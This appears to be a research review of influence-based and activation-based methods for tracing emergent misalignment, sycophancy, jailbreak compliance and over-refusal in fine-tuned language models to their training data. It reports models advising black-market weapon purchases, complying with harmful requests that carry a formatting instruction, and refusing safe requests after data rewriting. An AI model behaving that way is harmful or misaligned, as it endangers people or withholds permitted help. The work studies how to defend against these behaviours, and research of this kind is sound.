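When the target is a set of replies, influence scores still depend on how those replies are worded. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Concept Influence* with a version of Qwen2.5-7B they fine-tuned on extreme opinions. Asked about revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon on the black market and added remarks about identity checks, privacy and free speech. Ordinary influence scores for this reply pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, which have little to do with malice.

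Kowal and colleagues instead take the target from the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing a text. Some directions in this space correspond to traits. If **v** is the direction for malice, the target is

f(θ) = vᵀ a(x, θ)

where a(x, θ) is the activation of one layer on a text x. The influence formula stays the same, so a positive score means that more weight on a training example z moves the activation further in the direction of malice.

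The calculation still needs a text x, for which Kowal and colleagues used the replies in which the fine-tuned model showed the trait most strongly. The top reply alone gave much the same results as the top five. For **v**, they used published directions for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy (flattering the user).

### Filtering four datasets

They tested the scores on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. The harmful examples were extreme opinions, bad medical advice, code with security holes and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmful and half was normal replies. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each one, ranked the examples, removed the most or least influential and retrained. A language model then graded the retrained model for evil on a scale of 0 to 100.

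Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the evil score on all four datasets. Concept Influence was better than ordinary influence functions at both lowering and raising the score on every dataset. It also outperformed them on sycophancy, although a method that needs less compute did best on the opinions and medical data.

These results are limited because half the examples in the mixture were harmless, so a method could lower the evil score just by separating the harmless half from the harmful half, without ranking the harmful examples by their effect. Selection has a similar advantage, because even a random sample of the harmful half contains no normal replies to dilute it. On the insecure code, a model trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1%, while *Concept Influence* reports around 10% after training on the most influential subset. The method can therefore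 find examples that induce the behaviour, but this increase does not show how much filtering would reduce it.

### Cheaper projection methods

Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper scores from Concept Influence. With the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, the score becomes

−vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐL(z)

where J contains the derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, and ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to those activations. Replacing J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix as well leaves −vᵀ∇ₐL(z), which measures how strongly the training example pushes its own activations towards malice.

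Projection Difference estimates this push from the activations themselves:

vᵀ [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the training prompt, y is the response in the training data and y′ is the response the model would have given before fine-tuning. Vector Filter keeps only the first term, vᵀ a(x, y). It may therefore flag a response that resembles what the model already writes, even though training on that response would change little.

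Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations. But replacing J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix leaves out how the two texts share parameters, and they justify this step only by its efficiency. The argument for using these scores therefore depends on how well they perform.

For 1,000 training examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142 seconds, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time needed to fit the inverse Hessian. The two faster methods also run on the original model, so a developer can use them to screen data before fine-tuning on it.

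The methods that need less compute beat ordinary influence functions at finding the examples behind the evil trait among the opinions and the medical advice. On the maths mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely, and Projection Difference was less reliable than the influence-based methods. Presumably the model's representation of a wrong sum doesn't resemble malice, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model malicious. Projections measure that resemblance, whereas an influence score is meant to estimate the effect of training on an example.

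Vector Filter did best in a test on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, of which perhaps 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of this benefit may come from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data.

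### The unequal influence of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues used a dataset in which every example was supposed to be harmful, so their scores had to do more than separate good advice from bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's replies to 44 unrelated questions were acceptable. Afterwards, about 45% of its replies received a grade below 3, which counts as misaligned.

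They then removed 20% of the examples and fine-tuned the original model again. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies.

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Little change |
| 20% most influential | About 40% |
| 20% least influential | Nearly 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
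| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Each filtered result comes from 12 training runs, one for each combination of four random initialisations and three orderings of the data. A single run produces 440 replies, so random sampling of the replies alone can give the measured rate a standard error of up to 2.4 percentage points, about half the effect of removing the most influential examples. Averaging over 12 runs reduces this part of the error to at most 0.7 points.

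Paulo and colleagues built their target from the same 44 questions they used for testing, which could have made the scores look better than they are. But scores based on half the questions worked as well on the full set. EK-FAC did slightly better than gradient cosine, while an example's loss and length were poor predictors of its influence.

Readers can partly see how the most and least influential examples differ. One of the most influential tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses, post at random and hope for the best. One of the least influential gives fairly reasonable advice, telling a business analyst who wants to move into sales to read about negotiation and practise with friends. But when a language model graded the examples for wrongness and overconfidence, the grades correlated only moderately with influence. Selecting data by these grades also changed the misalignment rate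 less than selecting it by influence did.

### Comparison with a harmfulness classifier

This dataset was difficult for WildGuard, which is designed to separate harmful text from harmless text, because nearly all of it was harmful. Paulo and colleagues therefore ran another test with equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Filtering with either method now changed the misalignment rate by a similar amount.

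EK-FAC still produced slightly less misaligned models, although 4% of the examples it removed as most influential were good advice. It apparently ranked the bad examples that contributed most to misalignment higher than the others. But a classifier is much easier to run and may be sufficient when the harmful data are clearly different from the rest.

Harmful examples may be harder to separate from safe ones in real data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, tests whether they can find toxic examples in fine-tuning data. The methods performed substantially worse when the data also contained safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as appropriate replies to sensitive requests.

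### Weaker transfer between models

In the bad-advice experiments, influence scores from one model were less useful for another. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with scores from Qwen or Llama models, removing the most influential examples instead of the least influential generally made less difference than it did with OLMo's own scores. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also did best with their own scores in most cases. Scores from models in the same family did not clearly agree more with one another than with scores from other models.

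On automotive advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness explains only part of the disagreement.

In IF-Guide, by contrast, a small model could choose the tokens for a larger one. Insults may be similar enough across contexts for most models to link them to toxic completions, while the effect of bad career advice on unrelated behaviour may depend more on what a particular model has already learned. The tests also differ in that IF-Guide penalises 20 million tokens, whereas the bad-advice experiments remove about 1,200 short examples.

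### Lowering a behaviour and raising it

Paulo and colleagues changed model behaviour much more by using the scores to choose a small training set than by using them to filter the full one. They divided the career advice into ten equal groups by influence and trained a separate model on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher with the most influential group than with a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points lower with the least influential group. The rate mostly rose with influence across the groups in between, so the scores were informative across the whole dataset, not only at its extremes.

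Such experiments test whether the ranking is right, but a developer who wants a safer model needs to know how much filtering helps, and the effect was only five points. The bad advice was highly redundant. A random 5% of the data, or about 300 examples, was enough to make OLMo at least as misaligned as the full dataset did. Removing the most influential 20% leaves about 4,700 examples, nearly 16 times that number. Removing the least influential 20% raises the rate because the remaining examples are more harmful on average, which can happen even when the data is redundant.

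Filtering can do more when the harmful examples are a limited part of otherwise useful data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used an activation-based method to trace a harmful behaviour of OLMo 2 to examples in its DPO data that nobody had planted. The model complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained distracting text. Filtering the responsible examples reduced this behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected replies reduced it by 78%, with a modest loss of other abilities. Removing the data contributed by the models that had written the problematic replies reduced it by 85%. These results concern a single behaviour, and in the July 2026 study *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, no attribution method beat random removal on most of the behaviours tested.

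## Why removing influential examples can fail and what rewriting changes

Rosser and Lee wanted to know whether a developer can remove an unwanted habit from a chat model by finding the training documents that caused it, deleting them and retraining. They expected this filtering to work. They studied habits that come from ordinary fine-tuning data, where nobody knows which documents are responsible, whereas tests on emergent misalignment usually start from deliberately harmful data.

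### Seven habits of a small assistant

They started from the version of OLMo 3 7B before supervised fine-tuning. It had already been through pretraining and mid-training, which adds 100 billion tokens weighted towards maths, code, instruction-following and reasoning. Repeating the full fine-tuning for every test would have taken too much compute, so they trained LoRA adapters on about 25,000 documents, 1% of the usual data.

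The experiments covered seven behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, giving liberal answers, giving answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. A second language model scored the answers to 100 test questions per behaviour.

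The researchers ranked the training documents in four ways, one of which was EK-FAC. An activation method compared how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on each document with how it shifted them on questions that bring out the behaviour. A probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, learned to tell invented replies that strongly show the behaviour from replies that show its opposite. A language-model judge read each document and scored it from −5 to 5. For each ranking, the researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of the documents, retrained the adapter and compared it with one trained after removing the same number of documents at random.

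Targeted removal clearly reduced only refusal. For the other behaviours, it generally did no better than random removal. Deleting the 2,500 top-ranked documents left the model telling users that their feelings were valid as often as before, even though only 50 documents (about 0.2%) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removal using the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but that training run had gone badly in general, and the model scored like the starting model on every other behaviour too. For presenting both sides, deleting more and more documents in the judge's order reduced the behaviour no faster than random deletion.

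The tests could have missed small effects, because a rate near 50% measured on 100 answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The adapter was also a weak assistant. In a separate check, 49% of its replies counted as usable answers, compared with 98% for the published model.

### Habits that the model already had

Rosser and Lee then trained one adapter only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Both produced most of the same habits, including the liberal lean and the two-sided answers. Bold text and validation of feelings were less common than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase.

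Their preferred explanation is that mid-training had already given the model one or more assistant personas, each a bundle of habits that go together, and that fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like text brings out the persona along with its other habits. The mid-training data included Tülu 3, a collection of chat examples that the developers of OLMo 3 later reused in the fine-tuning set. If every document pushes the model towards the persona, deleting a tenth of them leaves nine tenths of the effect. The marker task has the same redundancy.

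Two further tests fit this account. In the first, starting the original model's reply with "Okay," made it behave more like the fine-tuned model on every behaviour except refusal, and for some behaviours closed the gap entirely. In the second, the published model's replies were cut off just before a habit appeared, and the original model, without any fine-tuning, mostly showed the habit when it continued them. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusing, so fine-tuning seems to have taught these two. Filtering reduced only one of them, so a habit learned in fine-tuning can still be hard to filter out.

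Adding documents also had the expected effect for refusal. When the quarter of the documents that the probe or the judge ranked highest for refusal was added to the coding problems, the resulting model refused more often than one trained on the full sample without its top 10%. Removing and adding the same kind of document had opposite effects, as expected if those documents cause the behaviour.

The results could also mean that fine-tuning does teach the habits, but through weak signals spread across all the data. To separate the two explanations, Rosser and Lee repeated some tests on the model from before mid-training, when it could hardly act as an assistant. Removal worked somewhat better there, mainly for validating feelings, and training on one subject produced a less complete set of habits. Both changes suggest mid-training matters, although this experiment covered only two behaviours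 and needed four times as much training.

The bold-text result is less secure. Rosser and Lee deleted the markers for bold text from the training documents and found that the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. A reader had the language model Claude attempt a quick replication and reported that removing the markers helped when it covered the right documents and not just the coding data. The reader also failed to reproduce the original increase in answers containing bold text, from 29% before fine-tuning to 96% after it. With a standard chat format, 69% of answers already contained bold text before fine-tuning. This would support the view that the tendency predates fine-tuning, but it leaves a much smaller increase for any filter to remove. The reader warned that the replication might contain errors and may have used different questions.

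### A control with known bad data

The methods' failure might mean that they do not work at all. To test this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They removed the 6,000 documents each method ranked highest and measured misalignment from 100 replies to each of eight questions.

| Documents chosen by | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Misaligned replies |
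|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | – | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known source of each document | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe removed nearly all of the misalignment, so their failure on the six habits other than refusal was not due to a broken method. The control gives weaker support for EK-FAC, which beat random removal by 1.8 percentage points. With 800 replies per model, the sampling error of that difference is about 1.7 points.

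This test was also easy for a judge because risky financial advice looks different from ordinary conversation, and each made up half the data. In the main experiment, the judge had to guess which of 25,000 ordinary documents might indirectly encourage a habit, and retraining was the only way to check its guesses.

### Separating bad data and ranking it

In Paulo and colleagues' bad-advice experiments, EK-FAC filtered better than WildGuard, a harmfulness classifier, when all the advice was bad. A classifier separates harmful examples from harmless ones, while an influence score is meant to rank examples by how much they change the model. The two results would be compatible if one experiment tested separation and the other tested ranking.

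The number of documents removed helps determine whether a method only has to separate harmful documents from harmless ones or also has to choose among the harmful ones. Rosser and Lee removed exactly as many documents as there were harmful ones, so accurate separation was enough for a perfect result, and every harmless document removed left a harmful one in the data. Paulo and colleagues removed only a fifth of their half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice. Even a perfect classifier could remove at most two fifths of the bad advice, so the outcome depended partly on which bad examples were removed. This may be why EK-FAC performed about as well as WildGuard there.

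But the distinction does not fully explain the control results. EK-FAC left 1,751 harmful documents in the data and the activation method left 1,942, yet the model trained after EK-FAC filtering was misaligned about twice as often. If EK-FAC had ranked the harmful documents by their effect, the ones it left should have had relatively weak effects. The target function may partly explain this. Paulo and colleagues' graded target cancels much of what good and bad replies share. Rosser and Lee describe their EK-FAC target only as the model's behaviour on a set of queries, and without a contrast between good and bad replies, the scores tend to favour common wording and subject matter.

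The two tasks also overlap. When Paulo and colleagues divided the bad advice into ten groups by WildGuard's scores and trained a model on each, misalignment rose with the harmfulness rating, though mostly less steeply than with influence. WildGuard could therefore partly rank examples even though it considered them all unsafe. Influence also reflected more than how far bad advice spreads to other subjects. Training on the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad answers within the subject of the advice, from about 95% to just under 80%, probably because some low-influence examples were poor at teaching anything.

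A judge or probe works only if it can detect what causes the behaviour. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, projection scores sometimes failed on wrong maths solutions, which do not look malicious. For openly harmful data, the evidence favours a judge, and EK-FAC has an advantage mainly when the harmful examples look alike and the developer can remove only some of them.

### Filtering that worked on preference data

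In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri had more success with a behaviour that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B refuses harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning. After further training with DPO, it still refused these requests on their own but complied with about 7% of those that ended in a harmless formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Ordinary safety tests miss this because they rarely include such instructions.

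The researchers found the behaviour without looking for it. They took the difference in activations between the model's replies before and after DPO for a sample of real user prompts, and between the preferred and rejected replies for a sample of training pairs. They then grouped the prompts and pairs by the cosine similarity of these differences, which revealed several changes, including bold titles, longer answers to greetings, and compliance with harmful requests that contained detailed instructions. A person still had to inspect the groups and decide which ones mattered.

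To trace the compliance, they averaged the difference between a harmful reply and a refusal over 150 prompts, which gave a direction **v**. The score of a training pair is

cos(**v**, a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻))

where a is the average activation in one layer, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. Adding **v** to the activations of the model before DPO raised compliance from zero to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction, and had little effect on requests without one. The direction therefore captured this behaviour specifically. The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the preferred reply complied and the rejected reply refused. An automatic grader had chosen the preferred replies from the output of 20 language models, and it had apparently rewarded compliance in these cases.

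Xiao and Aranguri compared this probe with a gradient method adapted from LESS, which needs no Hessian, and with a judge that rated the toxicity of the replies. They retrained the model from the same starting point after each change to the 378,341 pairs. The table gives the share of harmful replies and the estimated cost of ranking all the pairs. With the original data, 7.63% of replies were harmful.

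| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% | – |
| Gradient method | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% | $320 |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% | $30 |
| Judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% | $500 |

All three methods clearly beat random removal with only 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data. They are harder to rank against each other than to compare on cost, because the rate varied from 6.67% to 8.18% under random removal, so differences of about a point may come from retraining. The gradient method did worse with 30,000 pairs than with 12,000, which Xiao and Aranguri attribute to noise in its scores for examples that differ more from the target. Their explanation is plausible but rests on one result.

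Swapping the preferred and rejected replies worked best among the changes to individually ranked pairs, but part of its effect didn't depend on which pairs were swapped. Swapping 30,000 random pairs reduced harmful replies by about a third, probably because it weakened DPO training in general. Swapping the pairs the probe selected also lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised the share of safe requests the model refused from 6.8% to 11.2%. When the same pairs were removed instead, maths accuracy didn't change and the model refused 9.2% of safe requests.

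This success conflicts less with Rosser and Lee's failure than it appears to, because both studies changed when a model refuses. The compliance was also almost absent before DPO, so the model must have learned it from the preference data, and the pairs responsible were explicitly labelled with the better reply. Neither condition holds for a habit such as presenting both sides. Xiao and Aranguri tested only one behaviour in one family of models, and they note that their method has not been tested on supervised fine-tuning.

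### Changing the response instead of its weight

Filtering out influential examples may fail for two reasons. The influence scores may identify the wrong examples, or changing the weight of the right examples may be a poor way to use them. Luo and colleagues separated these explanations by selecting examples once with EK-FAC and then treating the same examples in different ways.

They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 64,000 examples in the same order. The target was again abstention, or declining to answer. For each model, they selected the 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) with the highest influence scores, which should strengthen abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should weaken it. They either deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept each instruction and replaced its response. The new response came from a pool of 80 general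 statements of inability to answer or a pool of 20 statements of willingness to comply. As a control, they did the same to random examples.

An influence score most directly describes the effect of deleting or doubling an example, but neither change reliably affected abstention. Abstention sometimes moved in the wrong direction, and using other weights or selecting half or twice as many examples did not improve the results. Rewriting examples raised or lowered abstention as intended, and the effect generally grew with the number rewritten. For rewrites that expressed abstention, the table shows how many unanswerable questions each model declined at the end of training.

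| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest scores rewritten | Lowest scores rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples beat rewriting random ones in every row, though for the lowest-scoring examples on Gemma the lead was less than two points. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples often produced a large shift early in training that later faded, while the effect of rewriting the lowest-scoring ones tended to keep growing. Training lasted only about 500 steps, so a longer run could end differently.

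The models also declined more questions that they should have answered. Rewriting the lowest-scoring examples lowered the share of OLMo2-7B's abstentions that were justified from 77% to 68%. For every 100 unanswerable questions in the test, correct abstentions rose from 47 to 63, but mistaken ones rose from about 14 to 30. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the two effects cancelled out. Luo and colleagues call the over-refusal minor, but that seems to understate it, since mistaken abstentions roughly doubled.

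The change was still more specific than a general tendency to refuse. It was largest for questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the two types that made up most of the target. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting influential examples did not consistently work better than rewriting random ones. On OLMo2-1B, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 38.7% to 36.2%, about as much as after random rewriting.

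### What the influence scores select

Luo and colleagues tested whether a simpler method could find equally useful examples. They trained a probe to recognise unanswerable questions and rewrote the examples it ranked highest. The probe's selection worked about as well as EK-FAC's when the new responses complied, but much worse when they abstained. Many of the examples the probe selected probably already contained abstaining responses, so the model learned little from the new ones.

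Probes may have done so well at filtering partly because a filter has to find examples that already show the behaviour. Rewriting helps most with examples where the behaviour would be appropriate but is missing, such as a doubtful question with a confident answer. Influential examples at both ends of the ranking were more closely related to unanswerable questions than the average training example was, but they were not the most extreme cases.

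They also compared EK-FAC with five alternatives on OLMo2-1B: TRAK, a plain gradient product, gradient cosine, gradient length and the loss on each example. EK-FAC had the strongest lasting effects, while most of the alternatives had effects much closer to those of random selection. Correcting for curvature therefore seems to have mattered more here than in the bad-advice experiments, where gradient cosine came close to EK-FAC. The comparison did not include a language-model judge, which could check directly whether an example answers a question that calls for abstention.

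Scores from a small model were useful for larger ones. The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5% of their highest-scoring examples and 49.5% of their lowest-scoring ones. When Luo and colleagues used the 1-billion-parameter model's ranking to choose examples for the other three models, rewriting those examples was still generally much more effective than rewriting random ones, although the size of the effect varied.

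### Safety refusal and its cost

The same procedure gave a similar pattern on OLMo2-7B when the target was refusal of harmful requests. The table shows three tests of resistance to harmful requests and XSTest, which Luo and colleagues use to detect refusal of safe requests. They report each benchmark so that a higher score is better.

| Treatment | Examples | WildJailbreak, harmful | Do Anything Now | HarmBench | XSTest |
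|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.693 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten as refusals | Highest scores | 0.880 | 0.750 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| | Lowest scores | 0.831 | 0.700 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| | Random | 0.795 | 0.673 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten as compliance | Highest scores | 0.334 | 0.567 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| | Lowest scores | 0.471 | 0.547 | 0.584 | 0.420 |
| | Random | 0.346 | 0.520 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
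| Doubled weight | Highest scores | 0.779 | 0.660 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| | Lowest scores | 0.784 | 0.657 | 0.863 | 0.544 |
| Deleted | Highest scores | 0.784 | 0.667 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| | Lowest scores | 0.784 | 0.677 | 0.825 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals made the model more resistant on all three tests but halved its XSTest score. Random rewriting had little effect on either. Luo and colleagues interpret the drop as over-refusal and suspect their target was too broad because it averaged refusals of many kinds of harmful request.

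XSTest is an imperfect measure of this drawback. The score fell to the same 0.252 when the new responses expressed compliance, which should make a model refuse fewer safe requests, so the score probably also counts failures to refuse unsafe ones. The model therefore did worse by the benchmark's standard, but the score alone does not show how many safe requests it refused.

Weakening refusal required less careful selection. Rewriting random examples as compliance lowered the WildJailbreak score to 0.346, almost as much as rewriting the highest-scoring examples did, and lowered the Do Anything Now score by more. On HarmBench, rewriting examples selected by influence weakened refusal clearly more than rewriting random ones.

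### Useful selection without a reliable prediction

An influence score predicts what happens when the original response counts more or less. The deletion results don't support this prediction and may contradict it. Deleting the examples that should strengthen refusal gave the same scores as deleting those that should weaken it: 0.784 on WildJailbreak and 0.825 on HarmBench.

Rewriting is a different change. By the relabelling formula, replacing z with a version z̃ that has a new response changes the target function by about

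(score of z̃ − score of z) / n

The second term is the effect of deleting the original, and deletion alone did little. Most of the effect of rewriting must therefore come from the new response. But the same pool of new responses had much less effect when they replaced randomly chosen ones, so the effect also depends on which instruction the new response is paired with. The influence scores were good at finding instructions where a new response had a large effect.

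The sign of the score mattered less than its size. Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, and on OLMo2-1B, choosing examples by the absolute value of their influence worked nearly as well as using the signed score. A large score of either sign seems to indicate that a question is closely connected to the behaviour, even when the sign is wrong about the effect of training on the existing answer.

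The first-order formula partly predicts the effect of rewriting. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the abstaining responses, without changing the model, the scores of the lowest-scoring examples rose most and became positive. This matches the larger final effect of rewriting those examples in three of the four models. Bayesian influence functions also gave the abstaining responses higher scores throughout training. Neither calculation predicted how much behaviour would change.

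Deletion could also have failed even if the influence scores are correct, because removing 2.5% of the examples may have an effect too small to distinguish from variation between training runs. Luo and colleagues tested whether abstention moved in the predicted direction, but did not compare the predicted and measured sizes of the change. Repeating the deletions with several random seeds would help show whether the predictions were wrong or the effects were too small to detect.

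Rewriting also requires knowing what a better response would be. A general refusal works for almost any unanswerable question, but a response that leans liberal or presents both sides too readily has no equally simple replacement. Nobody has yet tested influence-guided rewriting on the behaviors that Rosser and Lee failed to filter out.
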